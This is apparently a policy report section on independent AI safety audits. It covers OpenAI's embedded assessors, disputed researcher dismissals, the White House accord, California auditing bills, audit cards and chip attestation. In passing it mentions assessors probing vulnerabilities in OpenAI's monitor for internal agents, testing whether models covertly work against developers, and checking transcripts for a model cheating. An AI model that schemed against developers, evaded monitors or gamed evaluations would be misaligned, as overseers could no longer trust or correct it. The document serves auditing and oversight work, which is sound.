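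Funding is still an unsolved problem. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and says that funding should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. METR, which doesn't take payment from AI companies, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so it can't embed six people in every company that wants them. METR has acknowledged that it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers because it needs access to unreleased models and free computing power.

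### OpenAI's four assessors

Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, before OpenAI had a formal programme for admitting outsiders, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to its offices to test the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts and used computers that couldn't leave the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the vulnerabilities they found. CNA reports that the public got only a broad summary, and that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

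In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the priorities OpenAI then published for such work. The company wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it manages a risk adequately. Each consists of specific claims that can be tested against evidence. OpenAI said assessors should be able to challenge its assumptions and identify risks it had missed. It also wanted time to fix problems before publication.

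In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Their freedom to choose the test varies.

| Assessor | What it examines | How much of the test it chooses | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It tests four agreed claims on agreed models | OpenAI selects the employees it can talk to |
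| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards) | It sets its own priorities within that run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | It reviews OpenAI's tests and can also use some of its own | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
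| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | It uses its own analysis platform | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research recommends testing a developer's claims in this way. The auditor can design new tests, but the developer's claims still determine what it tests for. In the running example, an auditor could use its own tasks and harness to test the claim that the model is "below the danger level for cyberattacks", but might never test whether the model could help make a biological weapon if the developer had made no claim about that.

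According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's team will get relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

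*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, without payment. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can appeal to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive an unredacted report. Transluce says the arrangement doesn't amount to employee-like access.

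Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

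The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That assessment seems fair, because METR and Apollo can design much of their own work, which improves on repeating OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI helped decide which questions they would ask.

### The October dismissals

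An auditor's right to interview staff is less useful if staff are afraid to speak. In October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, publicly disputed the company's reasons. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

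Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied that he had shared the company's intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three researchers also warned that the dismissals were frightening their former colleagues.

OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three safety researchers it fired had all mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it hadn't dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. thezvi quotes the company's statement from the *Wall Street Journal* in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations on working with outsiders and remained committed to embedded assessments.

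Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. But employees who don't know which conversation led to a dismissal will probably avoid some conversations that the rules allow. Written rules about what staff can tell an auditor would protect employees who follow them, but would also make it easier for a company to justify dismissing those who break them.

### Who chooses the test under pledges and laws

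On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC notes that the companies' plans don't specify who will fund evaluators, what access they will have or how they will report. In practice, each company picks its evaluator and negotiates the test with it. An auditor who only reruns the developer's own evaluation might therefore satisfy the pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the accord.

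In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The policy nonprofit Fathom introduced the idea of independent verification organisations in 2025, proposing that governments license them to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would use such organisations nationally.

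Licensing could give auditors more control over the test, since a developer would have to satisfy an organisation that answers to the state. But Fathom describes its proposal as a marketplace, and if developers can choose among several licensed organisations, they may prefer one that accepts their tasks and pass marks. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, worries that evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue will "start rubber-stamping stuff", and sees government oversight as the remedy. A registry can help people find an auditor and check who it is, but being listed doesn't make an auditor's test independent of the developer's.

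The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it, according to NPR. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent evaluations of models that pose systemic risks. Exceptions include companies that have looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. The developer still appoints the evaluator, so their contract determines how freely the evaluator can choose the test.

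### What an audit report should disclose

Since contracts differ so much, readers need to know the terms of each audit. Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed a format for disclosing them in *Audit Cards* (2025). An audit card describes the auditor, the evaluation's scope and method, the auditor's access, how the auditor protected the integrity of the process, and how others can review the result. *Evaluation Cards* covers the test itself in more detail.

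An auditor could combine the two formats by adding a table listing who made each choice. Suppose the auditor in the running example reran the test, recalculated the developer's bound, and found that the model had solved eight tasks in both runs. The auditor's table might look like this.

| Choice | Who made it | What the auditor did | What difference it could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 tasks | Developer | Reused them without review | Unknown |
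| The 20 dropped tasks | Developer | Asked for them, and the developer refused | The developer's score could be anywhere from 12% to 28% |
| Harness | Developer | Reused it without review | A stronger one would probably raise the score |
| First attempts only | Developer | Compared the two runs task by task | The model solved 21% of the tasks within two attempts |
| Significance procedure | Auditor | Replaced the developer's formula with the exact method | The developer's upper bound is 21.0%, not 19.7% |
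| Pass mark of 20% | Developer | Asked for a dated record and received none | The exact bound passes only with a mark above 21% |
| Model version | Developer | Took the developer's word for it | Unknown |

This table contains no hacking tasks, code or training secrets. It would also prevent the developer from truthfully describing the audit as independent confirmation that its model is safe. The auditor should add who paid, who could block or redact the report, what access it asked for, and how much time it had.

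Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. If the developer later released the model with better hacking tools, the old result of 15% would no longer describe the product.

### What certified hardware can prove

An auditor who would otherwise have to take the developer's word for something can sometimes get technical proof through a process called attestation. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't normally inspect or alter. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if the program changes, and signs it with a secret key. An outsider can check the signature to confirm which program ran. In a well-designed system, attestation can also cover the model, the tasks and the result.

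In the running example, an attested record could show that a model with a particular fingerprint attempted 100 particular tasks with a particular harness, and that the scoring program counted 14 successes. The developer couldn't have secretly used a weaker model or changed the count. If the developer also attested the model that customers use, the auditor could check that the two fingerprints match. All of this assumes that the chip's manufacturer is trustworthy and that nobody has found a way around the chip's protections.

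The record would be just as valid if the harness were clumsy or the developer had dropped 14 tasks that the model solved. It also wouldn't show whether the score was the lowest from ten runs. To find that out, the auditor would need a complete log of runs and a way to stop the developer from running tests on other machines.

Attestation is more useful to an auditor who brings a separate test, because it can support double-blind evaluations like those in Google DeepMind's trial, where neither side sees the other's secrets. This removes one of the main reasons for refusing a separate test. But if only the final score leaves the sealed area, the auditor can't read the transcripts to check whether the model cheated or failed because of a bug in the auditor's own harness. The two sides would have to agree beforehand which transcripts the auditor can read.
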